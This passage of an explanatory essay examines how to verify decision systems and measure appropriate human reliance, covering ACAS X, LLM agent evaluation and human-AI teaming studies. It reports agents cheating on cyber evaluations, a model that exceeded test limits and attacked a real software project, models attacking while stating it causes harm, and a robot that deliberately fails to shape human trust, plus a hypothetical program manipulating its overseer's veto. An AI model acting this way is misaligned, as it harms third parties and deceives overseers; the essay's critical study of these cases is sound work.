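Lepird then gave five designs to regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations from several countries. Their comparisons changed the weights, and after a second search the three measures they most wanted to improve got better, while some others got slightly worse. Lepird acknowledges that some improvement was likely anyway, because the second search started where the first had finished. The thesis leaves out the names of the 12 measures to avoid exposing the sponsor's priorities, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-offs were reasonable.

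Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four kinds of simulation:

- replays of more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar;
- artificial encounters that match the statistics of US airspace, because near collisions are too rare to study from records alone;
- specific procedures, such as landing on parallel runways, sometimes with added mistakes by pilots or controllers;
- unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve.

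Experts reviewed the results and requested changes over six rounds. ACAS X reportedly reduced the risk of collision by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. The simulations have since totalled billions of flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, an account of the project by the computing centre MGHPCC.

In tests of approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS, a weakness that arose because its designers had not explicitly modelled these approaches. Nothing in the advisories indicated this gap. The designers learned of it because they had tested the procedure separately.

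Formal analysis can cover every case in a mathematical model, including those that simulations miss. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a theorem of this kind for ACAS X. If an encounter starts safely and the system only gives new advice from a defined safe region, the aircraft never collide in the model, however long the encounter lasts. The proof depends on assumptions, including some about the pilot's reaction time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends earlier models to games between two aircraft, because pilots who see the situation differently may interfere with each other despite good intentions. Simulation and proof complement each other because radar records can show whether real pilots behave as the proof assumes.

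### Why a language-model agent is harder to check

ACAS X has a fixed set of inputs, a short list of advice it can give, and a table that stays the same until somebody replaces it. A language-model agent can receive any text and take a very wide range of actions. It has no list of penalties for an expert to inspect, and a small change in wording may change what it does.

A system's errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only 35 per cent of the time, but if they all occur in the same attempts, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence in each step is therefore not enough to determine how reliable the whole task is. In its experiments with four models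 and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

Agents may also exploit a test or recognise that they are being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A high score may therefore mean that an agent found a flaw in the test rather than that it can do the task.

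### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An agent can also describe correctly what people want and then do something else. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access and with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

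In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. As they gave the model more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test, it more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would cause real harm, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even when they answered that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the person was real.

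The cause is uncertain, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The researchers recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model says it knows the situation isn't real.

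This gap undermines any test that relies on an agent's answers, including value alignment verification, which assumes that a machine acts on the preferences it reports. A district that uses a language-model agent should give it whole tasks in a realistic copy of the timetabling system and check what it does. The district can also keep the weight, the search and the power to publish in a conventional program outside the agent's control. The checks on the record, the computation and the weights would still apply to that program, and the agent's failures would be less likely to reach the bus depots.

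## Whether people rely on it when they should

*Appropriate reliance* means using a machine's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Without appropriate reliance, a system that passes every check on its own behaviour can still lead to bad decisions. To measure it, researchers have to compare what people did in each case with what they should have done.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

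Suppose a superintendent reviews 100 recommendations from the timetabling program, and the district later works out which were best according to the superintendent's own trade-off weight.

| | Superintendent accepts | Superintendent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Program right (80 cases) | 72 | 8 |
| Program wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |

*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that the superintendent accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. *Under-reliance* is the share of right ones that the superintendent overrides, here 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. Even if the superintendent finds the best timetable every time they override a wrong one, the district gets 72 + 8 = 80 good decisions, the same number as if the superintendent had accepted every recommendation.

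The overall acceptance rate of 84 per cent doesn't show whether the superintendent relied on the recommendations when they were right. Another superintendent could also accept 84 recommendations, including all 80 right ones and only 4 wrong ones, and the district would get up to 96 good decisions.

The table can also overstate how well people rely on the machine, because they may have reached the same answer before they saw its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded the person's own decision first. If the superintendent had already picked the right timetable in 60 of the 72 cases in the top left of the table, only 20 of the program's 80 right recommendations could have corrected a mistake. The superintendent accepted 12 of those 20, or 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent of the right recommendations overall.

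A trust questionnaire can't provide any of these numbers. It measures a general attitude, and both superintendents might give the program six out of seven. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68 per cent of people who worked with an attentive but less competent robot reported high trust in its judgement, as did 68 per cent of those who worked with a competent but largely inattentive one. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

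### Whether shared preferences raise trust

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested whether people trust a machine more when it shares their preferences. They had 54 University of Michigan students play a video game as a soldier who searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a robot recommends whether to send an armoured vehicle in first. Sending the vehicle takes about 15 seconds, but meeting a gunman without it reduces the player's health. The robot weighs health against time the same way the timetable formula weighs savings against stability.

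Each student played with three versions of the robot. One assumed that the student shared its weight. Another learned the student's weight and used it to predict their behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own weight. The third learned the student's weight and adopted it. In one experiment the robot started with a good estimate, taken from earlier data, of what students generally wanted. In the other it started without an estimate.

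| | Assumes its weight is shared | Learns but doesn't adapt | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 students)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
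| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting to a student's preferences raised trust a good deal when the robot started with no estimate of them, but not at all when it started with a good one. In that case, students were even less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that never learned, perhaps because a robot that changes is harder to predict.

The performance score combined remaining health and time according to each student's stated priorities, and it did not differ significantly between robots in either experiment. A University of Michigan news release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, nevertheless reports that team performance improved. Students felt they performed better with the adaptive robot, but the drone's report usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever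 the robot recommended. They agreed with the adaptive robot more often because it had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. These results show that shared preferences can raise trust, but not that they make reliance more appropriate.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) also compared low and high risk, but only in simulation. Simulated people kept trusting a robot whose preference weight differed from theirs when each site had a 30 per cent chance of a gunman, but lost trust in it when the chance was 70 per cent. The experiment with real students used only one fairly high level of risk, with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, so nobody has yet shown this difference in people.

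The simulated people's trust rose whenever a recommendation turned out at least as well as the alternative would have, and fell otherwise. As a result, trust was generally low when a very cautious person worked with an equally cautious robot, even though their preferences matched. For example, if three sites in ten hold a gunman, a robot that always recommends protection will seem to have wasted time at the other seven. Designing a robot to maximise trust could therefore lead it to give riskier advice than the person wants.

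### Asking for advice and letting it act

A machine can also share someone's decision without sharing their reasons, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each one. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, they argued as follows:

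- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care (matching decision and reasons).
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation (matching decision only).
- Stay at home, because overextending yourself would harm the friendship (matching reasons only).

People most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 per cent of the choices, compared with 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision. People may have wanted an alternative they could take seriously, although the experiment didn't test whether they changed their minds.

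The participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three. They no longer preferred the dissenting adviser, and no other adviser became a clear favourite. They refused all three more often when the machine would have more autonomy: in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks.

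This fits survey evidence that many people want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved. It also means that a district can't treat a superintendent's agreement with a program's values as permission for the program to publish timetables. But the tasks were hypothetical and had no correct answers, so refusing an adviser was not necessarily under-reliance. The researchers also inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire, and some people may have preferred the other decision.

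### Trivia experts with AI teammates

Trivia questions have correct answers, so errors of reliance are much easier to count. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised 24 matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Before each match or round, teams drafted two agents, at first knowing only their nicknames.

The matches tested two kinds of reliance. In the buzzer rounds, an agent could answer by itself and a wrong answer could cost the team points, so teams decided beforehand whether to leave it active or mute it. The study counts 387 of these delegation decisions, although its data summary describes the 387 as responses to buzzer questions and lists only about 150 decisions to mute. In the bonus rounds, the players agreed on an answer, saw what their two agents suggested, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 adoption decisions.

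| Bonus rounds | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing any suggestion | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were better than both their first answers and those they would have reached by choosing perfectly between their agents. When they were wrong and a correct answer was available, they failed to adopt it only 3.9 per cent of the time. When they were right, suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time.

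Some rates were much higher than those averages. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the players kept the wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time. There were only 31 such cases, but they account for about half of all the corrections that teams missed. Players who were confident in a wrong answer missed a correction 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for those who were unsure.

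The low rate of over-reliance is also partly due to luck, because at least one of the two agents usually agreed with the players when they were right. When neither agent agreed, the players abandoned a correct answer in 8 of 62 cases (12.9 per cent).

Teams were fairly good at muting their agents. Eight of the nine scored more than they would have with their agents always active, and together those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. These are estimates, since nobody can know who would have answered if a muted agent had stayed active. However, 73 per cent of decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, often after the agent had already lost points.

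The agents' answers were hard to judge. When teams chose between conflicting answers by comparing the agents' stated confidence, they were right only slightly more than half the time. They also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations, which were a poor sign of whether the answer was correct. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing people how well an agent does on each type of task before they delegate, but hasn't tested this with users.

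The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models would probably answer far more of the questions alone, so the players would have less to add.

### The same job or different jobs

The teams' success is surprising given earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI was better than the people, adding people tended to make the results worse.

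In the trivia matches, the agents were better than the players, but teams of the two beat either alone. Gor and colleagues had the questions written so that each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, and their players were experts at the game, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The matches show that adding a weaker human partner can improve on a stronger machine's results, but not that it usually does.

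The meta-analysis and the trivia matches offer little evidence about systems in which people supply preferences and machines supply computation. In nearly all the pooled experiments, people and AI did the same job, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Someone who is worse than the machine at spotting fake reviews may have nothing to add, but a superintendent can still supply the trade-off weight even if the program is better at searching timetables.

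The Michigan game is closer to this division of labor, but its calculation was easy enough for people to do without the robot. In the field experiment in car-parts shops, people adjusted the inputs to an algorithm and profits rose. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often people were right to step in.

A better test would give people a problem too large to solve by hand and count errors by their source. Suppose the program makes 20 wrong recommendations, 10 because of a misrecorded weight and 10 because of a faulty search. If the superintendent overrides 7 of the first group and 1 of the second, the overall rate of over-reliance is 60 per cent, but the rate is 30 per cent for errors about preferences and 90 per cent for errors of computation. Telling the superintendent to be more vigilant would do little about the faulty searches, which only another program could realistically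 catch.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more generally to this approach. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. By the usual measure, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately because its answer was right. But the answer covered only distance, and the hiker also needed to consider shelter or waiting.

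Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between small worlds, where the goals, options and possible outcomes are known, and large worlds, where some of them are not. Measuring whether people rely on a machine appropriately requires a correct answer to compare their decisions with, and a large world may not have one. The machine may even change what the person wants, which would change the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people work out their goals and choose how to decide, as well as pick an option.

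The objection applies to Boston, where a reliance score based on the district's formula would have counted accepting the 2017 timetable as correct, even though the formula left out disruption to families.

But the paper's title is stronger than its argument supports, as the paper reports no experiment and includes the concession that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems. Dividing the work can also turn part of a large-world problem into a small-world one. Once officials have settled the goals, weights and limits, which timetable scores highest is a matter of fact, and the district can measure whether people rely on the program to find it. The district needs other methods to find out whether the goals were right.

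### A robot that fails on purpose

When people rely on a machine too much or too little, its designers may want the machine to correct this itself. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot arm that does this. The arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watches. The person can let the arm pick up each object or step in and pick it up themselves.

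| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and updates the estimate when the person steps in or holds back. It also uses a model, fitted to data from 222 people, to predict how successes and failures change trust. It then plans the sequence of actions with the best expected overall result, accounting for how each action will affect what the person does next.

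Chen and colleagues tested this with 201 people online and 20 in person, using a robot that never failed. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, while a robot that did not account for trust started with the glass. People stepped in to save the glass 31 per cent less often online, and 71 per cent less often in person, when the robot left it until last. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher as a result.

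The robot behaved very differently in a simulation where it would drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person ought to step in. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that the person would trust it less and take over the glass. Dropping three bottles gives up a reward of 0.9, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass.

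Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36, and a robot that tried to make people trust it as much as possible averaged −1.65. Maximising trust therefore did worse even by the robot's own score. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the deliberate failures, and no real person took part in this version.

The plan gives the person a false belief about the bottles so that they make a good decision about the glass. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm could not speak, so it could not warn people instead. The plan also depends on their model's assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who knew that the robot sometimes failed on purpose would have no reason to trust it less after it dropped a bottle.

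People who don't know that a robot drops plastic bottles on purpose will waste effort on bottles it could have handled. If they find out, they can no longer treat its failures as evidence of what it can do, and they need that evidence to decide when to rely on it. A defender could argue that a dropped plastic bottle does no harm and that most people would rather be misled about it than lose a wine glass, which may be true of one evening's clearing up.

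The same planning can also win the machine trust it doesn't deserve. Suppose a timetabling program has recorded the wrong weight and predicts that the superintendent will block its next large change. If it plans around trust, it has a reason to propose several small, popular changes first, so that the superintendent examines the large one less carefully. Even if every small change were sound, this would weaken the veto that was supposed to catch the program's mistake. A program that only maximises its model of the shared goal has no separate reason to be honest, so designers have to impose honesty as a limit on how it may influence people.

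A program that can communicate should state its limits, but this may not be enough to make people rely on it appropriately. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, showing people the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect on whether they relied on it appropriately, but methods that made them think harder before accepting its advice helped. A district can use such methods openly, for example by having the superintendent choose a timetable before seeing the program's recommendation.

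The district can also plant errors without deceiving anyone, if it tells officials in advance that a few of the recommendations they review contain deliberate mistakes and reveals each mistake before anything takes effect. Officials would have a reason to keep checking, and the district could count how many of the planted mistakes they accepted.
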